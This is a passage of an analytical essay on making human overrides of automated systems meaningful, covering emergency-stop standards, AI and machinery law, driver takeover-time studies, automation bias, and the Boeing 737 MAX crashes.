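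A citizens' assembly brings together people chosen largely by lot, who hear evidence and make recommendations. In March 2024 Taiwan's digital ministry held an online assembly on fraudulent advertisements, many of which used AI-generated images of famous people. The ministry sent about 200,000 text messages to random numbers, and around 450 people took part. They supported making platforms verify who paid for an advertisement and share liability for the losses. In July parliament passed a law with similar requirements. Audrey Tang, who was digital minister during the assembly, gives it much of the credit. But the government was already under pressure to act against fraud, so it is unclear how much the assembly changed.

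San Diego is a less encouraging example. The city installed thousands of streetlights with cameras and sensors, describing them as a way to save energy and study traffic. Residents later learned that the police were using the footage. After protests, the city switched the cameras off in 2020 and set up a privacy advisory board. In 2023 the board voted against a police plan to put new cameras on 500 streetlights, but the city council approved it.

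Both bodies could only advise. Taiwan's assembly recommended something its government was willing to do, while San Diego's board opposed something its government wanted. Two cases don't prove much, but they suggest that an advisory board has the least influence when it opposes the government, which is when residents most need it. The Right-to-Override would have let San Diego's board delay the plan for 30 days, after which the council could still have gone ahead.

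### Whom people trust

Experts worried about losing control of automated systems before the recent advances in AI. Pew Research Center's *The Future of Human Agency* (2023) surveyed 540 technology experts on whether, by 2035, people would easily be able to control most decisions made with the help of machines. Of these, 56% expected that designers would not make this possible. The experts were not a random sample, so the essays they wrote are more useful than the percentage. The computer scientist Raymond Perrault argued that human control matters more as the risk of error and the harm a bad decision could do increase. His rule doesn't settle which people should have control, such as a signal engineer or a pedestrian. The researcher danah boyd thought people should ask who has power over whom.

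More recent surveys show that many Americans distrust both government and companies, the two most obvious candidates to control AI. In August 2024, Pew asked 5,410 American adults how much confidence they had in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 62% answered "not too much" or "none". When asked about companies developing and using AI responsibly, 59% gave one of those answers. In a further survey of 5,023 American adults in June 2025, 61% wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives.

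Attitudes vary by country and by wording. In early 2025, Pew also asked 28,333 adults in 25 countries whether they trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively. In the median country, 55% did. Americans were split fairly evenly on this wording, with 44% trusting the United States and 47% not.

These results support the premise that many people want more of a say, at least in the United States, but they are weak evidence for any particular way of providing it. None of the questions offered a citizens' board as an option, and people who distrust officials might distrust its members just as much. The questions were also about AI in general, and someone who fears chatbots may be content with AI in traffic lights.

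### Slowness, turnout, capture and expertise

The most obvious objection to collective control is that citizens act too slowly. A grid operator may have minutes to prevent a blackout, and a civic board can't meet that quickly. The Right-to-Override therefore leaves emergencies to engineers and has the board handle harms that persist for weeks. A one-day shortage would still end before the board met, so its members can influence such cases only by helping to set the limits and approve the fallbacks beforehand. This may be their most important job. Mushkani does not say whether a board could renew a 30-day hold, but unlimited renewals would turn its power to delay into a veto.

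Low turnout is harder to overcome. The 200 people in Barcelona's pilot were probably more interested in data policy than their neighbours, and people with two jobs or small children are less likely to attend meetings about signal timing. Choosing members by lot and paying them would help, because a small group can then represent a large city reasonably well. But most people ignore the invitation, as Taiwan's figures show. Organisers can balance the volunteers by age or district, but they can't easily correct for other differences between people who volunteer and people who don't.

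A small group is also easier to capture. A well-organised neighbourhood could use its seats to keep a signal plan that sends traffic through the next neighbourhood. Shackelford, who favours local self-government, accepts that small communities can ignore other people's interests, and he wants common minimum rules to limit the damage. Mushkani also acknowledges the danger of strategic overrides. His requirement to publish every override and its reasons would make abuse easier to spot, but residents who would receive the diverted traffic should have seats too. He doesn't explain how a city would choose the board's members, and this needs to be worked out before anyone adopts that part of the proposal.

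Most residents also know little about power grids, but engineers design and test the fallbacks. The board decides whether shorter waits for pedestrians are worth six seconds of delay for drivers, and engineers have no special authority on that question. But board members do need to know whether a fallback will do what its designers promise. A board that relied on Lemma 1 might have assured people with medical equipment that their total losses would stay within the cap, and its members would probably not have spotted the mistake. They would need their own technical advisers, paid by neither the operator nor the manufacturer.

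## What makes a human override meaningful

No single test of a good override will suit both a civic board's hold, which lasts for weeks, and an engineer's stop, which has to work within seconds. People can intervene in an automated system in at least five ways, which differ in when the person acts and what happens if nobody does.

| Intervention | Example | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
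| Stopping | A gardener presses the stop button on a robot mower | The mower keeps cutting |
| Replacing a decision | A resident turns the thermostat up from the 17 degrees its software chose | The room stays at 17 degrees |
| Approving in advance | A lock asks its owner before it opens for a courier | The door stays shut |
| Opting out | The owner of a smart speaker tells the company not to keep recordings | The company keeps them |
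| Appealing afterwards | A driver disputes the remote command that immobilised her car | The car stays immobilised |

Stopping a decision and replacing it are overrides in the strict sense, because they cancel what the system would otherwise do. Requiring approval in advance gives people more power over harmful actions, since the system has to wait for an answer, but it makes harmful inaction more likely. For example, a lock that opens only with its owner's approval will keep out a thief, but it will also keep out a paramedic if the owner is asleep.

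Opting out settles a whole class of future decisions. *Advancing Responsible Innovation in Agentic AI* (Chandra and Navneet, 2025) lists an opt-out from recordings among the user controls for Amazon's Alexa. An appeal comes after the decision has taken effect, so it may help a driver whose car will not start in her garage, but not one whose car has stopped on a level crossing.

Chandra and Navneet also argue that people who delegate decisions to AI should be able to regain control of them. That is a good principle for the arrangement as a whole, but many individual actions are irreversible. A homeowner can stop letting software run the garden sprinklers, but that won't undo the damage if the sprinklers have already flooded the cellar. People must therefore be able to override an action before it causes irreversible harm.

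### Tracking and tracing

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, trace it to a 2013 report by the campaign group Article 36 on British weapons, and say it still has no universally accepted definition. Campaigners wanted more than a human "in the loop" (present somewhere in the decision process), because that person might only press a button by reflex when a light comes on.

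*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposes two necessary conditions for such control. The conditions are based on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, under which people are responsible for an action if the process that produced it responds to reasons and is their own. For example, someone with severe agoraphobia may see that a person in the street needs help and still be unable to go out. It would be wrong to blame him, because the process that keeps him indoors does not respond to reasons.

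Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this theory to processes that include machines. Their first condition, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant human moral reasons and to the relevant facts around it. It must do the right thing today, and it would also have to behave differently if those reasons or facts were different.

For example, one piece of software learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It seemed to work well, but most of the wolf pictures had snow in the background. The software was detecting the snow, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

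Their second condition, tracing, requires that the system's actions lead back to at least one person involved in designing or using it. That person must understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have, and must also understand that others may legitimately hold them responsible. The person need not be in control at the moment of harm. A drunk driver may be incapable of driving safely when he crashes, but his responsibility traces back to his decision to drink.

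Tracing can fail even when everyone involved is competent and well-meaning. In one example, programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders are responsible for its use. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Tracing fails here because it requires someone who both understands the weapon's limits and accepts responsibility for its use.

### A lock that stays shut in a fire

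Suppose a block of flats has front-door locks that open, from either side, only when the manufacturer's server approves a request from the resident's phone. If a kitchen fire starts while the server is down, the resident can tap "open", but the door will stay shut.

The lock fails the tracking condition because it responds only to a message from the server, not to the resident's reasons for opening the door. Escaping a fire is about as strong a reason as anyone can have, yet it doesn't change how the lock behaves. On ordinary days the message arrives whenever the resident wants to leave, so the lock appears to respond to the resident, much as the software appeared to recognise wolves.

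Whether it fails the tracing condition depends on what people knew. The engineers may have known that an outage would keep the doors shut but assumed that the building's manager would add a mechanical release. The manager may have accepted responsibility for fire safety but believed that the locks opened by themselves in an outage. If so, nobody satisfies the tracing condition, which leaves a responsibility gap. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) defines this as a situation where no moral agent is responsible.

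Alternatively, one engineer may have understood the danger, known that people would rightly blame her, and approved the design anyway. The lock then satisfies tracing, but the resident is still trapped. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want tracing not only to identify a culprit but also to ensure that someone is able and motivated to prevent the harm. That makes a dangerous design less likely, but people can understand their responsibilities and still neglect them.

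A thumb-turn, a small knob on the inside that moves the bolt by hand, would solve the problem. The resident can detect a fire even though the thumb-turn can't, and the philosophers count human operators as part of the system that has to respond. Many smart locks have a thumb-turn, and building codes commonly require exit doors to open from the inside without a key. But people who write about user control can easily overlook it. For one smart lock, Chandra and Navneet list a password, two-factor authentication (a second proof of identity) and firmware updates, which help keep strangers out but give a resident no way to get out.

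The two conditions also leave open whose reasons should count. A lock that an abuser controls from his phone tracks his reasons well, and its actions can be traced to him. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system under meaningful human control can serve bad ends, and that deciding whose reasons are relevant requires a separate moral judgement. The arguments about owners, users and citizens are therefore still necessary.

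### Five practical conditions

An engineer designing a control panel needs something more specific than tracking and tracing. For a person's reasons to change what a device does, the person has to know what is happening and have a control that works. The order has to arrive early enough and leave the device in a better condition than before. For the result to lead back to that person, they must also have had the power to give the order and understood what it would do. An override therefore has five practical conditions:

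1. Authority: the person is entitled to give the order, and the device accepts it from them.
2. Information: the person can tell what the device is doing and what the order will change.
3. Time: the order can take effect before the harm does.
4. A working means: the control still functions in the conditions that make it necessary, such as a power cut or a network failure.
5. A safe state: the order leaves the device in the condition that does least harm.

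Liu and Xu include time in their account too, describing human control as the capacity to make informed choices "within adequate timeframes". An inequality makes this more precise:

**time to notice + time to decide + time to act < time to harm**

Time to harm runs from when the fault begins to the last moment when the order could still prevent the harm. For a machine that takes a while to stop, that moment comes well before the collision.

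Suppose first that a thermostat's software wrongly concludes on a winter evening that a flat is empty, and turns off the heating. The resident takes 40 minutes to feel cold, a minute to decide that the software is wrong and another minute to reach the dial. If the flat would become dangerously cold after six hours and the heating needs half an hour to make a difference, the time to harm is five and a half hours. The override takes 42 minutes, so it passes easily.

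The thermostat also meets the other conditions. Anyone in the flat may turn the dial, the display shows the temperature, the dial works without a network, and turning it warms the room. But an override that is adequate for one user can be useless for another. The same thermostat would fail if the only person at home were too ill to get out of bed, because there would be no limit on how long they might take to reach the dial.

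Suppose a car is travelling at 108 km/h, or 30 metres per second, and its software fails to register a stationary lorry 60 metres ahead. Hard braking at 8 metres per second squared would stop the car in about 56 metres, so the driver has only about 4 metres, or an eighth of a second, to notice the lorry, decide to brake and press the pedal. If that takes 1.5 seconds, which is optimistic for someone who has stopped paying attention, the car covers 45 metres before it begins to slow down. It hits the lorry at more than 90 km/h.

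The driver had the authority to brake, a clear view of the lorry, a working pedal and a safe state to aim for, but these four conditions were no use without enough time to act. A better pedal would not help, but the carmaker could give the driver more time by limiting the speed or fitting longer-range sensors, or it could make the car brake by itself. If it relies on automatic braking, it shouldn't tell regulators that the driver is the safeguard.

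The lock fails the inequality because the time to act has no upper limit while the server is down, however quickly the resident notices the fire.

### Emergency stops

Engineers dealt with many of these problems in factories long before household devices had network connections. The international standard ISO 13850 requires an emergency stop to be available at all times and to take priority over the machine's other functions. It is usually a red button on a yellow background that stays pressed in until someone releases it by hand. Even then, the machine must stay stopped until someone gives a separate command to start it. If Makris could override Yarbo's emergency shutdown remotely, as TechSpot reports, it fell well short of these requirements.

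ISO 13850 also treats the emergency stop as a back-up to guards and other protection, never as a substitute for them, and requires that stopping does not create a new danger. Another standard, IEC 60204-1, covers the electrical equipment of machines and distinguishes three ways of stopping:

| Stop category | What happens to the power | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | It goes off immediately | A small saw whose blade soon stops by itself |
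| 1 | It stays on while the machine brakes, then goes off | A heavy robot arm that has to slow down under control |
| 2 | It stays on during and after the stop | A machine that has to hold its position between tasks |

An emergency stop has to be category 0 or category 1, depending on a risk assessment. Category 2, which leaves the machine powered, is for ordinary stops because the machine might move again.

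Cutting the power to a saw is generally safe because the danger comes from its movement. But the blade may keep spinning for several seconds, and an operator might reach in too early. The EU's Machinery Regulation (EUR-Lex, 2026) therefore requires some guards to stay locked until the risk of injury has passed.

A ventilator moves air into the lungs of a patient who can't breathe unaided. A large red button that cut its power would satisfy the first four conditions but could kill the patient. The safe state is continued breathing, so hospital ventilators have alarms and usually a back-up battery, and staff keep a hand-squeezed bag nearby. A nurse who distrusts the machine's software has to ventilate the patient another way before switching it off.

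A moving car needs some of its power to stop safely. If all its power were cut on a motorway, the driver could lose power assistance for steering and, soon afterwards, for braking, and the car might stop in a traffic lane. The Machinery Regulation doesn't cover ordinary road cars, but it sensibly requires that the driver of a mobile machine can still steer it until it stops if the power supply to the steering assistance fails. A car similarly needs to make a controlled stop, ideally out of the traffic, before anything cuts its power.

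The same component can need opposite safe states in different places. A flat's front door should always open from the inside, but the text on EUR-Lex requires the doors of an enclosed platform that lifts people to stay closed if it stops between floors and someone could fall out. A manufacturer could put the same motor and latch in both doors, so the safe state has to come from analysing what could go wrong in each place.

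### Stopping a service that people depend on

Stopping a system that people rely on does harm, even if the stop is well designed. Suppose a city's traffic software starts giving some pedestrians too little time to cross. Switching off every signal would end that fault, but it would leave drivers and pedestrians to negotiate each junction themselves and might delay ambulances. The official in charge has to compare the harm of leaving the software on with the harm people will suffer while it is off.

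If stopping the system would do a lot of harm, the official may hesitate and leave a faulty system running too long. A good fallback, such as Mushkani's fixed timetable for traffic signals, reduces that harm and so makes it easier to decide to stop the system.

Fallbacks also work only for a limited time. A ventilator's battery may last for hours, while a fixed signal timetable could probably run for weeks. People may tolerate rotating power cuts for an evening but not for a month. Whoever orders a system to stop should therefore specify who can restart it and what they have to check first.

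Some fallbacks rely on skills that people lose without practice. A water company that automates its pumping stations may cut the night shift, and ten years later it may have nobody who can operate the valves by hand. It would still have the legal authority to switch off the software, but no way to run the stations without it. Regular drills would help preserve those skills, although they cost money and may slightly disrupt the service.

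Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that delegating extensively to AI could gradually reduce people's power over their own institutions, without any sudden disaster. They don't think delegation alone does this, because people may keep effective decision rights and ways to replace the system. The pumping station shows, on a much smaller scale, how an organisation could lose those options through ordinary savings on staff, without anyone deciding to give them up.

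### What four laws require

The EU's AI Act, its Machinery Regulation, Montana's Right to Compute Act and a Chinese standard for car doors all deal with human control over automated or electrically operated systems. They differ greatly in which of the five conditions they secure:

| Condition | AI Act, Article 14 | Machinery Regulation, autonomous mobile machines | Montana's act, as passed | China's door standard |
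|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Yes, for people assigned to oversee the system | Yes, but only to stop the machine, start it or move it to safety | No | Yes, for anyone who can reach the handle |
| Information | Yes | Yes | No | Partly, through marking |
| Time | Not expressly | Partly, through warnings | No | Partly, since nobody waits for power |
| Working means | Yes, but nothing specific about outages | Yes, including during a network failure | No | Yes |
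| Safe state | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, a door that can open |

The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the AI Act's rule on human oversight as amended in July 2026. Providers must supply high-risk AI systems in a form that lets the people overseeing them understand the systems' limits and detect anomalies. Those people must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output, and to halt the system in a safe state with a "stop" button or similar procedure. They must be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations.

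Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not specify how quickly a person must be able to intervene. It does require that people be able to oversee the system "effectively", and a court could reasonably decide that an override that always comes too late is ineffective. For some systems that identify people from biometric data, Article 14 also requires two competent people to separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses.

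The rule also covers only high-risk systems. These include AI safety components in road traffic and electricity supply, but an ordinary thermostat or robot vacuum is unlikely to qualify. The rule gives the power to intervene to people assigned by the organisation using the system, so it does not let a pedestrian override a badly timed crossing.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, a law that entered into force six days earlier, postponed them. They will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027, according to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* by the law firm White & Case. They will apply to AI in regulated products, such as toys and medical devices, from 2 August 2028, according to *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* by the law firm Paul, Weiss.

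Machinery will follow a separate route. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, part of the same amending law, the Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that until it does, manufacturers may rely on relevant standards made for the AI Act.

The Machinery Regulation, most of which applies from January 2027, has detailed rules for autonomous mobile machines, such as robots that drive around a warehouse. Where a supervisory function is relevant, a remote supervisor must receive a complete and accurate view of the machine's operation and an alert about present or impending dangers. The supervisor may only stop the machine, start it or move it to a safe position. This restriction limits the damage that a careless supervisor, or an intruder with the supervisor's password, could do.

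The supervisor may use these remote commands only when able to see the machine's movement and working area, directly or indirectly. Read literally, this could prevent a remote stop when a camera fails, which is when the supervisor might want one most. But the regulation also requires the machine to carry out its safety functions by itself and to be unable to operate if the supervisory function is inactive, so safety does not depend on a distant person reacting in time.

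It also deals with the failure that trapped the resident in the burning flat. Losing power or the network connection must not lead to a hazardous situation or prevent a machine from stopping once someone has given the command. Machines driven by remote control must stop automatically if no validation signal arrives within a specified time. These rules are a good model for an ordinary door lock, though they may not cover one.

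The Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025) originally contained a fairly strong override rule for critical infrastructure fully or partly controlled by AI, but the legislature later removed it. The rule would have required operators to be able to disable the AI's control and return to human control "within a reasonable amount of time". They would also have had to consider the disruption a shutdown might cause and test a fallback for running the facility without the AI. The original bill thus addressed authority, working means and the consequences of stopping, but was vague about time.

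As enacted, the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) requires only that the operator develop a reasonable "risk management policy" after deploying the system. The policy must consider a recognised framework for managing AI risks, and a plan prepared under federal requirements is enough to comply. Such frameworks recommend planning for failure, so an operator might well include a shutdown procedure, but the act does not require one.

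The act also covers only systems that make a "consequential decision" or are a substantial factor in making one, and it does not define "consequential decision." In January 2026 the Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025) still listed the bill as "requiring shutdowns" of critical infrastructure under AI control, which would mislead anyone who read only the title.

The amendment may also make a future shutdown rule harder to defend. The act allows the state to restrict the private use of computers only when necessary for a compelling government interest. The original bill listed the ability to shut down AI-controlled infrastructure as one such interest, but the final version replaced it with the development of a risk management policy. The list is not exhaustive, so Montana could still argue for a shutdown requirement, but with less support in its own statute.

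China's standard for car doors is much narrower and more exact. Many newer cars have electrically operated doors with handles that lie flush with the bodywork. In October 2025 bystanders in Chengdu could not open the doors of a burning Xiaomi car, and the driver died. In February 2026 China's industry ministry published a mandatory standard that requires every car door except the tailgate to have mechanical releases inside and outside. It applies to new models from January 2027, and already approved models have two more years to comply.

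A mechanical release works without a battery, a network or an account, so it is a surer way to provide a working override than either EU law. The standard also regulates how the inside release is marked, because passengers in a smoke-filled car can't use a lever they don't know about. It doesn't guarantee that they have enough time, since an injured passenger may be unable to pull the lever, but it means they don't have to wait for electricity. Lawmakers could apply the same approach to connected front doors by requiring a thumb-turn on the inside of each one.

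## Why people often fail to override automated systems

A person can use a mechanical door release just by pulling it. Many other overrides require someone to monitor software that nearly always works, notice when it fails, and then outperform it at short notice. Most people do this badly, and psychologists understood many of the reasons before home computers were common.

### The work that automation leaves behind

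In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote about chemical plants and similar industries, with some examples from aircraft. She argued that designers who distrust human operators automate every task they can and leave the operators the rest. In practice, the operators watch the system and take over when it fails. Because they no longer do the routine work, they lose the practice that prepared them for emergencies.

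An experienced operator can move an industrial process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while a beginner overshoots one way and then the other. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a screen may perform like a beginner when he has to take over. He can't easily tell whether a strange reading comes from the fault or from his own clumsy correction. He also needs more skill than usual, because something has already gone wrong.

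Operators who monitor an automated plant also know less about its current state than those who run it by hand. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for what the process was doing, but there is no time for this in an emergency. She also reported a worry that the early automated plants depended on operators who had learned the job by hand, and that later generations would not have their skills.

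Monitoring an automated system is difficult. Experiments have found that even highly motivated people can't watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. An alarm can alert them to a problem, but someone still has to notice if the alarm breaks. Requiring operators to write down the readings doesn't help much, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. The control system may also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. Bainbridge called monitoring "an impossible task" when the computer was installed because it makes better decisions than the operator, since it is unclear how the operator could tell which decisions are wrong.

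Her paper is a short argument based on other people's studies, and some of the evidence is anecdotal, such as her report that operators at one automated plant would switch the process to manual unless managers were present during the night shift. But the argument probably applies more strongly to connected devices than to factories. Plant operators had at least trained for the job and monitored the process all day, whereas the owner of a partly automated car may never have practised taking over from it.

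### Taking back the wheel

Researchers have measured part of this problem in driving simulators. In a typical experiment, software drives while a volunteer sits in the simulator, sometimes reading or watching a film. Then an alarm sounds or an obstacle appears, and the researchers time how long the volunteer takes to brake, steer or press a button.

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies of how long drivers take to resume control from an automated system, with 4,556 participants in total. The studies produced 520 average times, one for each group of drivers under each set of conditions. The mean of those averages was 2.72 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds. The standard deviation covers only variation among the averages, so it leaves out differences between individual drivers in the same experiment.

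Multiplying the time by the car's speed gives the distance it covers before the driver does anything:

| Time to take over | Distance at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) |
|---|---|
| 0.69 seconds (fastest average) | 21 metres |
| 2.72 seconds (mean of the averages) | 82 metres |
| 5 seconds | 150 metres |
| 19.79 seconds (slowest average) | 594 metres |

A driver who needed 2.72 seconds to touch the brake would hit a stationary lorry 60 metres ahead before they could override the system.

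The slowest average is less alarming than it looks, because those drivers had a 60-second countdown and most presumably saw no reason to hurry. Zhang and colleagues found that people generally take longer to respond when they have more time. Holding a phone or other device was more worrying, because it added an average of 1.33 seconds, in which a car at motorway speed travels 40 metres.

Takeover time covers only the driver's first action, and the car still has to slow down or change direction afterwards. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviewed 100 articles on the subject. On average, drivers needed 2.65 seconds to respond, and the warning time researchers recommended gave them another 6 seconds. To provide the full 8.65 seconds, a car travelling at 30 metres per second would have to detect the problem about 260 metres away.

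Even that would not be enough for everyone. Liang and colleagues point out that a fair number of drivers need much more time than average. A carmaker can't simply warn everyone very early, because drivers may mistake an early warning for a false alarm and ignore it. Liang and colleagues suggest adjusting the warning to the driver and the traffic, which would require the car to predict how quickly each driver will respond.

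The averages may be too high or too low. Only five of the 129 studies used real cars. People might react more slowly in a simulator because a crash can't hurt anyone, but volunteers also expect something to happen, which probably makes them faster. The averages also leave out volunteers who never reacted. Zhang and colleagues warn that their results can't show how much time is safe, since crashes depend on extreme cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep.

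People who take over quickly can also do it badly. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving* (Sekadakis and Yannis, 2025), a later meta-analysis of 51 studies, found that shorter takeover times were associated with harsher manoeuvres, less steady lane-keeping and moderately more crashes. This may be partly because emergencies force people to act both quickly and roughly, so slower reactions would not necessarily have prevented those crashes.

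For *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected recordings from 364 drivers on real roads, in cars that could steer and control their speed under supervision. In 2,031 cases, the car was closing in on the vehicle ahead when its automated driving switched off. In 78.5% of these cases, the minimum time to collision (how long the cars would take to crash if neither changed speed) was lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before.

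In cases where the driver braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after control switched from the software to the driver, so the danger tended to peak just after the switch. This doesn't show that the drivers made things worse, because a gap that is already shrinking keeps shrinking until the brakes take effect, and nobody knows what the software would have done if it had stayed on.

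Wang and Zhou also found that in 65.6% of takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver had begun to act before the system switched off, so many drivers must have been paying attention. However, the recordings came from cars fitted with openpilot, a driving system that enthusiasts install themselves, and these enthusiasts may watch their cars more closely than most drivers do.

### Accepting wrong advice and rejecting good advice

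Many automated systems give advice and leave the decision to a person, who has plenty of time to disagree. People may still go along with a mistake because of automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how this bias can lead people to overlook problems the system hasn't flagged or to act on wrong advice. Most experiments test only whether people act on wrong advice.

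The results vary widely. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes one of the largest effects, which comes from an older study of 27 radiologists by Dratsch and colleagues. The radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figure fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

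*People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (University of Washington, 2025) describes an experiment in which people showed little bias when they chose job candidates without help. When a simulated AI system gave them severely biased recommendations, they followed those recommendations about 90% of the time.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found a much smaller effect. It compared 1,592 members of the American public with cadets at the US military academy at West Point. The public followed incorrect advice in 9% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested medical experts who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, wrong advice led an expert to abandon a correct judgement. Time pressure didn't make this more common, but it made the resulting errors larger.

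Some of the variation comes from what the researchers counted. The 7% is a share of all assessments, including those where the AI was right, while the radiologists' figures separate right suggestions from wrong ones. Motivation may also matter. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that reported automation bias and four that did not. Those four all used experts doing tasks that suited their work. Several of the nine used online workers who judged matters they had no stake in, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. But expertise doesn't fully prevent automation bias, as the radiologists showed.

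Effort also affects whether people correct an error. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) asked 2,784 people to check whether an AI system had copied emissions figures correctly from company reports. Participants who had to supply the correct figure whenever they flagged an error accepted more wrong figures. Bonus payments for accuracy had no consistent effect, and people who were sceptical about AI caught more errors than people who liked it. People will probably correct a thermostat less often if they have to redo the whole schedule to change one bad setting than if they can turn a dial.

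People also make the opposite mistake of rejecting correct advice. In the West Point study, both groups did this more often than they accepted incorrect advice. In the pathology experiment, AI advice caused experts to make 38 mistakes, but it also corrected 29 that would have remained if they had ignored it completely.

Overrides have also made results worse in real workplaces. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that introduced a computerised test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. Managers could overrule the test's recommendations, and those who did so more often hired people who left sooner. The managers may have valued qualities other than staying in the job, but the study offers little evidence that they used private knowledge to choose better employees. A good override helps people intervene when the system is wrong and leave it alone when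 it is right, so how often people use it is a poor measure of its quality.

### Green's case against relying on oversight

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that legally requiring a human check can do harm if people can't perform it. He reviewed 41 policies on matters such as risk scores for criminal defendants. Many let officials use a questionable algorithm as long as a person has the final say.

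Green argues that people generally can't do what policies requiring human oversight of algorithms expect of them. They follow bad advice, override good advice, and often fail to tell the two apart. Oversight therefore makes a flawed algorithm look safe without making it safe, so agencies adopt systems that the public might otherwise have rejected. These policies also shift responsibility from the people who bought the algorithm to the employee overseeing it.

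The claim about human ability is too strong as a general rule. A 3.9% rate of following wrong advice is much less worrying than the radiologists' results, so the quality of oversight seems to depend heavily on the person and the task. The claim about legitimacy is plausible but harder to test, because nobody can observe which algorithms governments would have rejected without the promise of a human check. Bainbridge had already written that humans would stay involved partly because the public would not accept high-risk systems without them. If that is the main reason for keeping a human involved, there is little pressure to find out whether that person can do the job.

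Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, then submit both to public review. He doesn't propose removing people from these decisions, but he rightly puts the burden of proof on the agencies. Applied to cars, his approach would require a company that names the driver as its safeguard to test ordinary drivers, including those who react slowly and have had nothing to do for the past hour.

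The comparison should also include decisions made without the system. A judge with no risk score also makes mistakes, and a flawed algorithm with unreliable human oversight might still do better than the judge alone. Green's test can account for this if the agency measures how well people and software perform together instead of assuming that each will catch the other's errors.

### Restoring the check

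The obvious reply to Green is that these failures come from bad working conditions, which designers and employers can improve, and there is decent evidence for this. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took over about a second faster the second time than the first, so a car on a motorway would travel 30 metres less before the driver took control. Drivers also took over about 1.4 seconds faster after a sound or vibration than after a visual warning alone, although this comparison rests on only a few studies. Zhang and colleagues recommended spending less effort on inventing new alarms and more on training drivers, and forbidding handheld devices wherever a takeover might be urgent.

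Practice may not help as much outside the laboratory, because a volunteer who has just had one emergency expects another, while a driver might go five years between them. Bainbridge recommended letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or giving them a simulator if that was impractical. She acknowledged that unforeseen faults can't be simulated, so training for extreme situations has to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. She also thought the most reliable systems might need the most training, because their operators get the least experience on the job. Companies that automate to save money may be reluctant to pay for that training.

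Reducing the workload can help, but adding software doesn't always reduce it. Bainbridge describes a study in which a computer aid made performance worse because the operators still made every decision and also had to check the computer. The same problem could affect remote assistants helping too many robotaxis at once.

Some popular design fixes have disappointing results. Explanations of an AI system's advice, which are meant to help people spot flaws, don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong answers, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. Another fix is to have the system stay silent when it is unsure. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with clinicians and found that it limited the harm from bad advice but led them to miss more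 real cases. Some may have taken silence to mean that nothing was wrong.

Human override works best where people have time to think, regular practice and an easy way to disagree. It works poorly for failures that take only a few seconds. Bainbridge thought these required a reliable automatic response, "whatever the investment needed". If that was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she wrote, the process should not be built.

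### The Boeing 737 MAX

Airline pilots train regularly in simulators, so they are among the people best prepared to override an automated system. Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people even though each cockpit had switches that could stop the software responsible.

The software, called MCAS, adjusted part of the tail to push the nose down if a sensor indicated that the aircraft was pitching up too steeply. It relied on one sensor at a time, and on both flights that sensor was wrong. Each time the pilots corrected the aircraft, MCAS could push the nose down again five seconds later. Two cut-out switches disconnected the electric motor that moved this part of the tail, and the pilots could then move it with a hand wheel.

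Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the problem as a familiar failure called a runaway stabiliser and respond within about four seconds. But it had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The faulty sensor also set off several other warnings. The control column shook violently, and the two pilots' instruments showed different readings. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had not tested how pilots would react to this combination. A committee of the US House of Representatives reported that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and had described the result as catastrophic.

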